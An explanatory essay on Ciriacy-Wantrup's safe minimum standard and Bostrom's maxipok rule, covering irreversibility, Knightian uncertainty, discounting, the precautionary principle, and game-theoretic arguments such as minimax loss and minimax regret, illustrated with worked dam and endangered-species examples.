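# The safe minimum standard in conservation economics and the maxipok rule

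## What kind of decision are the two rules meant for?

The safe minimum standard is a rule from conservation economics about when to let a species, or another renewable resource, disappear. The resource economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup introduced it. Vaughn (1997), in *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation*, traces it to Ciriacy-Wantrup's 1952 book *Resource Conservation*. Most later writers use Richard Bishop's version from *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (1978), which is to avoid extinction unless the social costs of doing so are unacceptably large.

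Maxipok is a rule of thumb for people who act out of concern for humanity as a whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it in *Existential Risks* (2002): maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any future in which humanity escapes existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The quoted wording is from *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from Forethought, a research organisation that now disputes the rule.

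Both rules are meant for decisions about whether to risk an irreversible loss when the odds are poorly known and most of the people who would bear the loss are not yet born. The safe minimum standard grew up in a literature about condors and elk, and maxipok in one about nuclear war, engineered viruses and badly programmed superintelligence. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, find much the same premises behind every defence of the standard: irreversible harm may bring very large losses, nobody knows whether it will, and fairness to later generations belongs in the analysis. Bostrom's reasons for treating existential risks separately overlap with these. He cites the size of the harm, the futility of trial and error, the difficulty of assessing the probabilities, and the stake that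 all future generations have in the result.

Suppose a government is considering a dam that would destroy the only habitat of a fish. The dam's power and water are worth $10 million more, in today's money, than the dam costs to build and run. Nobody has a use for the fish now, but in a hundred years it might yield a medicine worth $1 billion, or nothing.

### Irreversible loss

A loss of any size is irreversible when no later decision can undo it, whatever people are then willing to pay. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, points out that most of economics deals with mistakes people can recover from: governments repeal bad policies, recessions end, and countries rebuild after wars. People can also recover if the dam loses money, but the extinction of the fish would be irreversible. Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered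 Species*, a longer paper from the year before his article, allows that genetic engineering might one day re-create lost species, but adds that it could not bring back a species nobody had known about.

When a fish species goes extinct, the loss is permanent for the species and for anyone who might have used it, but society can learn from it and treat the next river better. Nobody gets a second attempt after an existential catastrophe, which is why Bostrom rejects waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage. He classes threats to the Earth's biodiversity as "endurable", along with moderate global warming and recessions, even severe ones, because humanity could survive them. So the extinction of a species, the standard case for applying the safe minimum standard, would not ordinarily trigger the maxipok rule.

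### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight (1921) proposed using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. An insurer that covers ten thousand houses faces risk, because it can estimate the rate of fires from past records. A government deciding about the fish has no such record, because a species can die out only once. Economists now use "Knightian uncertainty" to describe situations where the decision-maker can list the possible outcomes and say what each would be worth, but has no probabilities for them.

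Where probabilities exist, the usual way to combine the possibilities is to take an expected value: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. If the fish had a one-in-ten chance of yielding the billion-dollar medicine, destroying it would carry an expected loss of $100 million, before any allowance for the century's wait. (Economists often replace dollars with utility, a scale on which a lost dollar hurts more the poorer one is. That takes care of ordinary aversion to risk, but it needs probabilities just as much.)

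Bishop gives two reasons why nobody can supply a figure like the one in ten. First, changes in tastes, technology and population will change what counts as a resource. The bison was once the basis of the Plains Indians' whole economy; by the 1970s it was an attraction and a source of genes for cattle breeders. Second, biologists know rather little about what already exists. By the estimates Bishop cites, now half a century old, science had yet to discover 8.5 million of some 10 million species, and researchers had screened about 2 percent of flowering plants for alkaloids, the class of compounds that includes morphine and quinine. Some American states had paid bounties for horseshoe crabs, which turned out to be useful for detecting bacterial toxins.

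Under the principle of insufficient reason, a person with no information should treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Bishop and Scott use their own example of a dam to show that the resulting probabilities depend on how the analyst lists the outcomes. Their dam cools the river, and the fish cannot spawn below a certain temperature. Sediment may or may not create new, warmer spawning grounds downstream. If the analyst lists two outcomes, extinction and survival, extinction gets a probability of one half. If the analyst splits survival into two outcomes, one where the water stays warm enough and one where the fish survive by using the new grounds, extinction gets one third, even though the river is the same. Bishop and Scott think the real position is worse, since a planner cannot list all the outcomes either. They call this deeper ignorance "nescience".

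Bostrom, by contrast, holds that people must act on their best current subjective estimate of a danger, however shaky. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, given what people knew at the time.

The two positions may be closer than they sound. Bishop and Scott accept that a decision-maker might reasonably guess that one group of plants is more likely to become useful than another, but they deny that anyone can turn that guess into a rigorous number. Someone who follows maxipok has to rank the options by their chance of an OK outcome, which is less demanding than putting a number on each chance. Whether even a ranking is possible depends on the case.

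### Discounting and cost-benefit analysis

If the medicine ever comes, it will come in a hundred years. Economists convert later gains and losses into present ones by discounting. At a yearly rate *r*, a loss *L* that falls *t* years from now counts today as *L*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. At 3 percent, a dollar lost a century from now counts as about five cents, because 1.03^100 is about 19. The usual justification is that five cents invested today at 3 percent would grow into that dollar, and that later generations will probably be richer.

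In a cost-benefit analysis, the analyst weights the benefits and costs of each option by their probabilities, discounts them, and recommends the option with the largest net sum. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the billion-dollar medicine is worth about $52 million today. If its probability is one in ten, the expected loss from losing the fish is $5.2 million, which is less than the dam's $10 million, so the analyst recommends building the dam. If the probability is one in five, the expected loss is $10.4 million, and the analyst recommends leaving the river alone. The recommendation therefore depends on a difference in probability that nobody can measure.

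The result also depends on the discount rate. Circular A-4, the US government's guidance for regulators, requires analysis at both 3 and 7 percent, according to *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a note from the White House budget office (OMB). *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that OMB rescinded a 2023 revision of the circular in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text. At 7 percent, the medicine is worth little more than $1 million today, and the dam passes even if the medicine is certain.

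Bishop and Scott doubt that this is fair to people living a century from now. The standard defence is that economic growth will leave those people better able to look after themselves. Bishop and Scott reply that gross domestic product overstates past progress because it omits environmental damage and the depletion of natural capital, and that nobody knows how long the growth of the last two centuries can continue. One could add that growth compensates only for losses that money can make good, and a rich descendant cannot buy back the fish. Discounting is harder to accept when applied to lives instead of money. The Australian Treasury lecture notes that at a 5 percent discount rate, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all 8 billion people alive today. It adds that future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue over the risks that others take for them.

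Good practitioners do not apply the sum mechanically. Bishop describes a procedure that he draws from the economists John Krutilla and Anthony Fisher. The analyst first asks whether the dam is worth building if the fish are ignored, and some projects fail at this stage. The analyst then compares the dam's value with whatever benefits of keeping the fish can be measured. If the dam still comes out ahead, the analyst considers benefits that were not measured, such as the satisfaction people take in knowing that a species exists, or quasi-option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open while one learns more. Krutilla and Fisher then give preservation the benefit of the doubt, but how much is a matter of judgment rather than calculation.

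### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules, some much stronger than others, for acting on threats before the science is settled. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, quotes a mild form from the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In the dam example, the government may still build, but doubts about the fish's fate don't justify skipping a cheap breeding programme.

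The Wingspread Declaration, from the late 1990s, places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Since nobody can prove that a fish will never matter, this burden can amount to a ban if officials apply it literally. Strict precaution explicitly forbids any action that might cause serious irreversible harm, whatever the cost of forbidding it. A planner who follows it needs to know only that the dam may wipe out the fish, not how likely that is or whether the dam is worth $10 million or $10 billion. Bostrom accepts what he takes to be the precautionary principle's core, that people must act on subjective risk, but warns that stronger readings about the burden of proof "can easily become unreasonably simplistic".

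The standard complaint against strict precaution is that refusing to act carries risks too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose criticism Ethics Unwrapped summarises, calls the precautionary principle incoherent because its supporters count the harm an activity may do but overlook the harm that stopping it may do. Without the dam, the valley may flood, or a coal plant may supply the electricity instead. If the coal plant threatens another species, strict precaution forbids both the plant and the dam, and the planner has no permitted way left to supply electricity.

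In an early example, Bishop cites with approval the economist Allen Kneese's argument that saving the small extra cost of coal-fired electricity did not justify the dangers of widespread nuclear power. In 1977 coal looked like the cautious choice, but it has since proved to be a major cause of climate change, a lasting harm of the sort Kneese wanted to avoid. The complaint has less force against the Rio wording, which requires only cost-effective measures, and against any rule that lets a high enough cost override the precaution.

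Charles Perrings, whose version of the principle Bishop and Scott discuss, tried to combine caution with expected-value calculations. His planner uses expected values where history and science supply usable probabilities. Otherwise, the planner decides which outcomes are believable and counts the worst of them in full as a cost of the project, which Perrings calls the "focus loss". The dam is charged $52 million and fails if a medicine from the fish is believable, but it is charged nothing and passes if everybody finds the idea far-fetched. Bishop and Scott are unconvinced because what people find far-fetched will change over the years, and the fish will be extinct by then.

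### Maximin

The focus loss is related to an older rule, maximin, which chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is best. When stated in terms of losses, the rule is called minimax loss. (Minimax regret is a different rule, which compares how far each choice could fall short of the best choice in hindsight.) If the government builds, the worst outcome is a gain of $10 million from the dam and a loss of $52 million from the medicine, for a net loss of $42 million. If it does not build, the worst outcome is no change. Maximin therefore favours saving the fish. Like strict precaution, it ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-million chance of a medicine counts as much as a probable one. But it would let the government build a dam worth more than $52 million, which strict precaution would not.

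Ciriacy-Wantrup compared his standard to maximin, and Bishop thought the comparison made it too conservative. If the largest possible loss from the extinction of the California condor were $300 million, under maximin society would pay $299,999,999 to prevent it, however unlikely the loss. People do not behave like that when they drive cars or buy insurance, and governments do not when they plan defence or public health. Bishop also objected that maximin requires a known worst case, which nobody has for an endangered species. An opponent of the dam can always replace the billion-dollar medicine with a cure worth a trillion, and the dam would then have to be worth more than $52 billion to pass.

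## What does the safe minimum standard require?

Ciriacy-Wantrup's original standard can be applied without knowing what a lost resource would have been worth. It covers renewable resources such as soil, groundwater, forests and wild animals, which recover from heavy use if people ease off in time. Ciriacy-Wantrup (1951) explained the idea to California farmers in *Dollars and Sense in Conservation*, the year before his book appeared. His example was the passenger pigeon, which nobody could restore once the breeding stock was gone.

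### The critical zone

The critical zone is the range of depletion in which further losses may no longer be reversible at an acceptable cost. Pumping too much groundwater can compact the basin that holds it, or draw in salt water. Overgrazing a slope can start gullies, which soon make a field uneconomic to farm. Ciriacy-Wantrup also describes damage that is harder to see. In some cutover forests near the northern Great Lakes and on dry grasslands further west, burning and overgrazing had let poorer plants replace valuable ones. Such land may still have good plant cover and little erosion, yet be prohibitively expensive to restore to its former use.

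He meant "prohibitive" in an economic sense. In *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard*, Seidl and Tisdell (2000) point out from a close reading of the 1963 edition of *Resource Conservation* that irreversibility there depends on technology, what people want and social institutions. Depletion is economically irreversible once undoing it would cost more than people think it worth, which can happen well before it becomes biologically irreversible.

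Suppose the native trout in a lake are worth $60 million to the people who live around it. If overfishing cuts the stock from 100,000 to 40,000, the trout recover after two closed seasons. At 10,000, they need a hatchery and cleared streams, which cost $15 million, and the town pays. At 5,000, biologists could still rescue them, but it would cost $80 million, more than the trout are worth, so nobody will pay. The loss is then economically irreversible, although thousands of trout remain. Somewhere near zero, the stock could not recover however much anyone spent.

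The economic threshold in this example lies between 5,000 and 10,000 trout, but the town will not know that in advance. Seidl and Tisdell therefore place the critical zone just above the threshold, and a cautious manager keeps the stock out of it. If the zone extends up to 20,000 trout, the safe minimum standard is to keep the stock above 20,000.

The economic threshold can also move. It would fall if hatcheries became cheaper or if the town came to value its trout more. Ciriacy-Wantrup noted that when farm prices rose, farmers returned to soils they had abandoned years earlier as too expensive to restore. Calling a loss economically irreversible is therefore partly a forecast and, as Seidl and Tisdell stress, partly a value judgment. The standard covers more than extinction, but its boundaries are less definite than those of a rule that covered extinction alone.

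### From the critical zone to a standard

To apply the rule, a government first has to find out where the critical zone lies, which requires studying institutions as well as biology. Ciriacy-Wantrup wanted any study of conservation policy to begin with the institutions, such as property rights, taxes and credit, that shape how heavily people use a resource. The biology is difficult too. Some authors have equated the standard with a minimum viable population, the smallest population likely to survive in the long run. Seidl and Tisdell object that each population would need its own study, and that in most cases nobody can determine the number.

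The government then has to turn "stay outside the critical zone" into rules people can follow. Ciriacy-Wantrup suggests two ways. The government can specify a result and leave the method to the farmer, such as no gullies, a maximum volume of soil lost per acre each year, or a minimum weight of forage per acre left after the grazing season. Or it can specify practices, such as ploughing along the contour of a hill, leaving a certain number of seed trees per acre, or avoiding certain fishing methods.

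A simple ceiling on use works for a groundwater basin, because everyone takes the same thing from it. On a mixed farm, a ceiling would have to add up wheat and milk in some common unit such as calories, which is why he thought practices usually work better there. Officials can also fit practices to local conditions. Seidl and Tisdell cite research by Elinor Ostrom, and by Acheson and Wilson, which found that communities managing a resource in common also tend to regulate how members may use it rather than how much they may take.

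The remaining step is to find the cheapest set of measures that keeps the resource out of the critical zone, counting the costs to everyone and not just to the landowner. Economists call this cost-effectiveness analysis. They take the goal as given and compare ways of reaching it, so they don't have to put a price on the resource itself. In a 1961 article on water quality, Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed keeping enough dissolved oxygen in rivers for fish to thrive, and cited as an advantage that nobody would have to express the benefits of cleaner water in dollars.

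Some inexpensive measures work by changing incentives. A property tax, for example, falls every year on the present value of land, which includes the profit the land is expected to yield in future. If a farmer expects a profit in twenty years, the government in effect taxes it every year until then, which gives the farmer a reason to take it sooner by exhausting the soil. A tax on each year's income avoids this problem. Bishop and Scott, replying to economists who dismiss the standard as heavy-handed regulation, say that it is a target, which a government may pursue with taxes, subsidies or bans. They suggest that "safe minimum state" would have been a less confusing name.

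Reaching the standard is also only a first step. Once a resource is safely outside the critical zone, Ciriacy-Wantrup wanted governments to look for further gains by trial and error, as a farmer does. He did not expect governments or farmers to find the exact point at which net returns are greatest. He wanted policy to be steady, because a farmer who expects a price support to end after the next election may deplete the land while the support lasts.

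### The assumption that protection is cheap

Ciriacy-Wantrup accepted, for the sake of safety, that some of the effort put into staying out of the critical zone would prove unnecessary. He thought this waste was moderate compared with the possible losses and with what countries spend on defence or on preventing epidemics. This was partly because most land users would not have to change anything. Farmers in northern and central Europe kept their soils far above the critical zone because it was profitable, and much American farmland was in a similar state. Vaughn quotes his claim that meeting the standard internationally "benefits many nations and harms none".

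Bishop adds, from the later editions of the book, that protection is usually cheap if people rather than natural processes cause the threat and if work begins before the situation is desperate. For a species, the government needs to maintain only a remnant population and its habitat.

Ciriacy-Wantrup weighed this small cost against a loss of flexibility. A society that lets one resource after another go has fewer ways to adapt when conditions change, and he believed that overspecialisation had ruined species and whole civilisations. The claim is sweeping, and he conceded that nobody could be sure that losing any given acreage would endanger a nation's prosperity. But his argument holds as long as disaster is a real possibility and avoiding it costs little. If avoiding it costs a lot, the argument depends much more on how likely the disaster is.

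Bishop used the California condor, a large vulture, as a test case. About 50 birds were left in 1977, and their last major nesting area was also a promising site for oil and gas. Bishop estimated that leaving the area and other parts of the habitat undeveloped would cost about $3 million a year, mostly in postponed oil production. That was about one percent of what Americans spent on chewing gum. He thought the estimate was probably too high, because he had assumed that oil would stay at around $10 a barrel, and a rising price would make it less costly to leave the oil in the ground for later.

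The comparison makes saving the condor look cheap, but it covers only one species. An earlier critic had asked what it would cost to save all the others. Bishop answered that the condor was unusually expensive because it nested above oil, and that most threatened species should cost much less. He left the combined cost as a question for research. That cost matters because he also cites an estimate that 20,000 plant species were under threat worldwide, and a government could be unable to afford to save them all even if each one cost little.

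Seidl and Tisdell doubt the premise for a different reason. They argue that conservation problems in the 1950s and 1960s were still mainly local, and that it was probably fair to assume most uses of resources already met the standard. Depletion has since become global, and economies and ecosystems have become more interdependent. Staying out of the critical zone may now require changing what large numbers of people do, which costs more and is harder to organise. They do not estimate how much more it costs, so their argument gives a reason to check the premise but does not refute it. Ciriacy-Wantrup's own condition about starting early is another reason to check it, because a resource that is already badly depleted can no longer be protected cheaply.

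### The cost clause

*Resource Conservation* states that the standard "should actually be realized under all conditions". There is little reason to dispute this when protection is cheap. The requirement is harder to defend when protection is expensive, and Bishop's cost clause addresses this by making an exception when the social costs are unacceptably large.

The break with Ciriacy-Wantrup is less sharp than it looks. In his 1977 paper, Bishop credits the idea partly to Ciriacy-Wantrup's own later work. The model there is a homeowner deciding whether to buy fire insurance, who usually pays a small premium but may choose to live with the risk if the premium is unacceptably large. Bishop and Scott also note that Ciriacy-Wantrup called the standard "an objective of conservation policy", and they presume that other objectives could sometimes come first.

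To apply the clause, an economist estimates the cost of protection as

*C* = *B*<sub>d</sub> − *B*′<sub>p</sub>

where *B*<sub>d</sub> is the net benefit of the development that society would give up and *B*′<sub>p</sub> is whatever benefit of preservation the economist can measure, after subtracting the direct costs of conservation. In the example of the dam, *B*<sub>d</sub> is $10 million. If anglers and walkers would pay $2 million in total to keep the river as it is, and protecting the fish costs nothing extra, then *C* is $8 million. The billion-dollar medicine does not appear in the formula, so nobody has to guess its probability.

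The remaining question is whether $8 million is too much. Bishop calls this a question of fairness between generations, since either people now living bear the cost of protection or later generations bear the risk of a large loss. Economists can supply the figure and put it in perspective, as he did with chewing gum, but he says society must decide how much "we" should give up for "their" sake.

Krutilla and Fisher, whose cost-benefit procedure gives preservation the benefit of the doubt, reach almost the same rule as Bishop. He restates their criterion as preserving the species unless the measurable cost is unacceptably large. But he and they differ over what makes a cost unacceptable. Krutilla and Fisher would consider $8 million too much if it probably exceeds the benefits that nobody could measure, such as the value of keeping options open, while Bishop would consider it too much if it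 is an excessive sacrifice to ask of the present generation. The two tests can therefore give different answers for the same cost.

Seidl and Tisdell accept that Bishop himself placed the decision outside economics, but they think that because his rule mentions social costs, economists are likely to assume that cost-benefit analysis can determine whether those costs are acceptable. Seidl and Tisdell argue that it cannot, because any measure of acceptable cost already contains judgments about how income and power should be shared. They quote the German economist Ulrich Hampicke, who asks for whom the costs are unacceptable. He suggests that a fairer distribution of wealth would remove the problem in many conservation conflicts in poor countries.

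### Later versions of the rule

Later writers have used the name for rules of quite different strength. Bishop and Scott propose treating the standard as a "soft constraint". An economist assumes for the analysis that the species must survive with very high probability, and then works out how much people would have to give up. This is the cost of sparing later generations the uncertainty. The government may still refuse to pay it, so this use of the standard commits nobody to preservation, and Bishop and Scott think even mainstream economists should not object to it. They also defend a stronger use, in which ordinary decisions are left to markets and cost-benefit analysis, but preservation becomes the rule of thumb when an activity threatens a species' survival, unless people judge the cost excessive.

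Alan Randall and Michael Farmer, in a 1995 paper that Bishop and Scott quote, focus on procedure. In their version, a threat to biodiversity triggers "a serious and searching decision process" before anyone may relax the standard. They want to rule out routine trades in which a society gives up 90 cents' worth of biodiversity for a dollar's worth of ground beef and counts the difference as a gain. A government could still choose the beef, but it would first have to decide openly to set the standard aside. Bryan Norton and Michael Toman likewise separate everyday choices from those with large, lasting and irreversible effects, and reserve the latter for public debate.

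J. C. Rolfe gave the mildest version in 1995, writing that the standard's important role may be to flag the preservation issues that deserve more detailed attention. Seidl and Tisdell report that T. M. Crowards similarly regards it as a supplement to cost-benefit analysis that draws attention to effects an analyst might otherwise overlook. They think this abandons the original idea. Ciriacy-Wantrup turned to a physical standard because he did not believe that an analyst could deal with deep uncertainty by taking the most probable value and reducing it, but on Rolfe's reading the standard leads back to that kind of calculation.

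The choice of version can decide whether the dam goes ahead. Under Ciriacy-Wantrup's original rule, the government leaves the river alone and looks for the cheapest other source of power. Under Bishop's, it builds only if it considers $8 million too much to give up. An analyst using the soft constraint only reports the $8 million, while Randall and Farmer would insist on a special inquiry before anyone approved the dam. If the standard only signals that a case needs closer attention, the government orders a more careful cost-benefit study. At a 3 percent discount rate and a one-in-ten chance of the medicine, the expected loss of $5.2 million plus the river's $2 million would be less than the dam's $10 million, and the government would build.

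People who say that the safe minimum standard supports a policy may mean different versions of it. Bishop's version keeps protection as the default and does not require estimating the size of the unknown benefit first. These seem to be the most distinctive features of the original standard, and Rolfe's version gives up both.

### The dispute over ecological thresholds

All of these versions assume that something like a critical zone exists. Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues (2020) tested a broader form of that assumption in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*. They searched 36 meta-analyses, covering more than 4,600 measured effects of environmental change on natural communities, for levels of pressure above which the effects suddenly grew much larger, and rarely found any. The effects mostly became larger and more variable as the pressure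 increased. The team concluded that scientists are unlikely to be able to put numbers on safe limits.

The usual reply is that uncertainty about the threshold is the reason for leaving a margin. Ciriacy-Wantrup told farmers in 1951 that nobody could be sure when a falling resource would become too expensive to restore. Seidl and Tisdell criticize later economists, including Rolfe and Crowards, for writing as if an analyst could calculate the threshold and a planner could then allow use right up to it. Simulations by Hillebrand's team give the reply some support. Modest variation in the data hid thresholds that the researchers had built into their models, so failing to detect a threshold is weak evidence that none exists.

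Seidl and Tisdell describe a result by Charles Perrings and David Pearce that shows why the margin matters. Economists ordinarily set the best level of an activity where one more unit brings as much private benefit as it does harm to others. If the harm jumps at a threshold, there may be no such point. Suppose each boat on the trout lake brings in $100,000 and does $10,000 of damage, until a fifty-first boat makes the stock collapse. The calculation gives fifty boats, which leaves no margin. If the true limit is forty-five, allowing fifty destroys the fishery. Perrings and Pearce conclude that society has to choose a margin of safety by ethical judgment, because maximising expected welfare will not provide one.

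But the reply answers only half of the objection. A margin helps when a threshold exists but its location is unknown. If damage increases smoothly, no level of use stands out as the one to avoid, and a government that picks one as its standard is making an ordinary trade-off. How much this matters depends on the resource. A species has a point of no return, because it cannot recover after the last breeding animals die, while soil fertility and water quality may decline gradually. Even then, Ciriacy-Wantrup's definition can still apply, because the cost of restoration may rise smoothly and eventually exceed the most that people are willing to pay. The threshold then depends on their willingness to pay as well as on the state of the soil or water.

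Mavrommati, Bithas and colleagues (2016), in *Integration of ecological–biological thresholds in conservation decision making*, proposed that conservation scientists and economists work out usable thresholds together. Their example was the planetary boundaries, a set of proposed global limits on pressures such as climate change and nutrient pollution. The findings of Hillebrand's team make that look difficult for whole ecosystems. Defining the standard by practices avoids part of the problem, since a forester can leave seed trees standing without knowing the exact point at which the forest would fail to regrow. But someone still has to decide how many trees to leave, and each extra one is timber the owner cannot sell. Greater uncertainty about the threshold requires a wider margin, which makes it harder to assume that protection is cheap.

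## Can the safe minimum standard be derived from a theory of rational choice?

Protecting a species is easy to justify when it costs little and losing it might be a disaster. In a 1978 article, Bishop looked for a stronger argument in game theory. If planners who don't know the probabilities of different outcomes should minimise the largest possible loss, and preserving species does that, then anyone who chooses rationally has a reason to adopt the safe minimum standard. In 1991, Bishop and Richard Ready concluded that this argument fails. Economists have since proposed other foundations for the standard, but these support narrower rules or require information that a planner may not have.

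### Minimax loss and the insurance game

In a game against nature, society is the only real player. It chooses a strategy, and "nature" stands for the state of the world, such as whether a new disease appears. The planner knows the loss from each combination of strategy and state but not how likely each state is. Bishop's planner follows the minimax loss rule, choosing the strategy whose largest possible loss is smallest.

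Suppose, with invented figures, that preserving a rare plant costs $10 million, and that a certain disease would cost $100 million without a cure. The plant holds the cure, but nobody knows whether the disease will ever appear. If society preserves the plant, it loses $10 million either way. If it lets the plant die out, it loses $100 million if the disease appears and nothing if it doesn't. Preservation has the smaller maximum loss, so a planner following minimax loss preserves the plant. Economists call this the insurance game, because the $10 million works like a premium.

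A planner has no obvious reason to look only at the worst case. The worst-case rule comes from two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so each can expect the other to try to inflict the greatest possible loss. Bishop and Scott concede that nature has no such motive. Margolis and Nævdal (2004), in *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems*, object that the rule amounts to treating the worst outcome as certain.

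Bishop, who also found minimax loss too conservative, argued in 1977 that when protection costs less, the caution looks less excessive and the planner can be more confident that preservation minimises the largest loss. If the plant costs $10 million to save, the planner needs to know only that the possible loss exceeds $10 million, not by how much.

### The lottery game

Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, found that a second game, just as plausible as the first, leads to the opposite choice. In this game the disease is certain to come, but nobody knows whether the plant holds the cure, so preserving the plant is like buying a lottery ticket. If the plant holds the cure, society loses only the $10 million it spent on preservation. If it does not, society loses $110 million, because it pays for preservation and still suffers the disease. Letting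 the plant die out costs $100 million in both cases. Preservation therefore has the larger maximum loss, and a planner who wants to minimize the maximum loss lets the plant die out.

A low cost no longer justifies protection under minimax loss. If saving the plant cost one dollar, the worst result of saving it would still be a dollar worse than the worst result of losing it, so the planner would refuse to spend the dollar even if the plant almost certainly held the cure. Ready and Bishop concluded that the standard has intuitive appeal but "cannot be motivated by game theory".

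Applying minimax loss only to cases that resemble the insurance game might limit the damage, but it would exclude most real species. Suppose that nobody knows whether the disease will appear or whether the plant would cure it. The worst result of preserving the plant is then a loss of $110 million, when the disease appears and the plant is useless. The worst result of losing the plant is a loss of $100 million, so the planner lets it go. In this example, minimax loss supports preservation only if the planner is sure that the plant would work when needed, and people don't know that about most endangered species.

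The same problem arises in the earlier dam example. Maximin seemed to favour the fish, because a medicine worth $52 million counted as a possible loss from building the dam. But the fish has not yielded a medicine yet, so an analyst could equally count the medicine as a possible gain from leaving the river alone. Leaving it alone then brings $52 million or nothing, while the dam brings $10 million in either case. The worst result is nothing if the river is left alone and a gain of $10 million if the dam is built, so maximin now favours the dam, even though only the baseline has changed.

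### Minimax regret

Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations*, proposed to repair the argument by changing the decision rule to minimax regret. For each state of the world, the planner calculates how much worse each choice would do than the best choice for that state. This shortfall is the regret. The planner then picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

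In the lottery game, if the plant turns out to be useless, the planner who preserved it regrets the $10 million spent on preserving it. The $100 million lost to the disease doesn't count, because society would have lost it anyway. If the plant does hold the cure, the planner who let it go regrets $90 million, the difference between losing $100 million and spending $10 million. The regrets are the same in the insurance game, so in both games the planner preserves the plant, risking a regret of $10 million rather than $90 million.

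| Choice (figures in $ million) | Loss if the plant proves useful | Loss if it proves useless | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance game: preserve | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Insurance game: let go | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Lottery game: preserve | 10 | 110 | 110 | 10 |
| Lottery game: let go | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The table also shows why minimax loss leads to inconsistent choices. The two games have the same losses in the column where the plant proves useful. In the column where it proves useless, both losses are $100 million higher in the lottery game. Society suffers this extra loss whatever it does, so the loss is no reason to choose differently. Palmini appeals to an axiom that the mathematician John Milnor called bonus invariance, under which the choice should stay the same if every option gains or loses the same amount in one state of the world. Minimax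 regret satisfies this axiom, but minimax loss does not.

Regret also puts a limit on what society should pay. Let *C* be the cost of preservation and *L* the loss that the species could prevent. The largest regret from preserving is *C*, when the species proves useless. The largest regret from letting it go is *L* − *C*, when the species would have prevented the loss. The planner therefore preserves the species if

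*C* < *L* − *C*, or *C* < *L*/2.

The planner pays up to $50 million to avoid a possible loss of $100 million. In Bishop's example of a condor whose extinction might cost $300 million, the limit falls from $299,999,999 to $150 million. Palmini therefore says that the standard is not absolute, since it depends on how much development society would give up, and that it puts the burden of argument on developers.

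An expected-value planner would preserve the species if *C* < *pL*, where *p* is the probability that it proves useful. This limit equals the minimax regret limit when *p* is one half, so a planner who minimises the largest regret behaves, in these games, as if the species had an even chance of preventing the loss. If the real probability is 5 percent, expected value justifies spending up to $5 million on the plant, and minimax regret justifies up to $50 million. The principle of insufficient reason would also give one half if the analyst listed two outcomes, but that probability changes when the analyst splits an outcome in two, while the largest regret stays the same.

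Minimising regret can justify spending far more to save a species than maximising expected value does. Bishop and Scott cite a 1996 estimate by R. David Simpson and Amy Craft that one more species is worth about $33,000 to pharmaceutical research. An expected-value planner who cared only about drugs would spend no more than that. If the worst case is the loss of a medicine worth $52 million, a planner who minimises regret would spend up to $26 million. Bishop and Scott point out that the estimate leaves out farming, energy and the services that ecosystems provide, and that Craft and Simpson later found that the value depends heavily on the choice of model. But even a much higher estimate would leave a large gap between what the two planners would spend.

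Under minimax regret, oddly, an option that the planner rejects can change the choice between the remaining options. Suppose that preserving the plant costs $40 million. In the insurance game, the largest regret is $40 million from preserving the plant and $60 million from letting it go, so the planner preserves it. A developer then proposes a resort that would destroy the plant. The resort would earn $30 million if the disease never appeared, but if it did appear, visitors would spread it and society would lose $200 million. The resort's largest regret is $160 million, so the planner rejects it. But its possible $30 million profit raises the largest regret from preserving the plant to $70 million, while the largest regret from letting the plant go without building anything stays at $60 million. The planner therefore switches to letting the plant go, even though the resort won't be built.

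Minimax loss does not have this defect, since an extra option cannot change the worst result of the others. Each rule has an oddity, however, and a planner who chooses between them has to accept one. Seidl and Tisdell similarly object that, even with Palmini's repair, people can still dispute which game and which decision rule to use, and the planner still needs estimates of the costs and benefits. *L* is the hardest to estimate, and if someone can imagine a disease twice as costly, the amount that society should spend on the plant doubles.

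### Axioms for choosing without probabilities

Bishop and Scott look for support in the part of decision theory that starts with conditions any rational choice should meet and works out which rules satisfy them. They rely especially on a 1972 paper in which Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz deduced from four such conditions that a planner with no information about probabilities should judge each option only by its best and worst results. Maximin is one of the rules that qualify. Bishop and Scott take this as an answer to the charge that maximin is irrationally conservative.

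Arrow and Hurwicz's result answers that charge, but it does not establish the standard. Maximax, which picks the option with the best possible result, also meets their conditions, and in the insurance game a planner who follows it lets the plant go, since the best result of doing so is no loss. The same conditions appear to exclude minimax regret, which compares options state by state rather than by each option's best and worst results, so a defender of the standard cannot easily use both Arrow and Hurwicz's result and Palmini's.

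Other theories apply to planners who know something about the probabilities. One biologist might put the chance of the disease at 4 percent and another at 12 percent. A planner who averages the two gets 8 percent and an expected loss of $8 million, too little to justify spending $10 million on the plant. But that planner has assumed that both biologists deserve equal weight. In a 1997 paper on decisions where experts disagree, Richard Woodward and Bishop argued that if a planner has no well-defined probabilities, "the use of ad hoc probabilities may not be rational".

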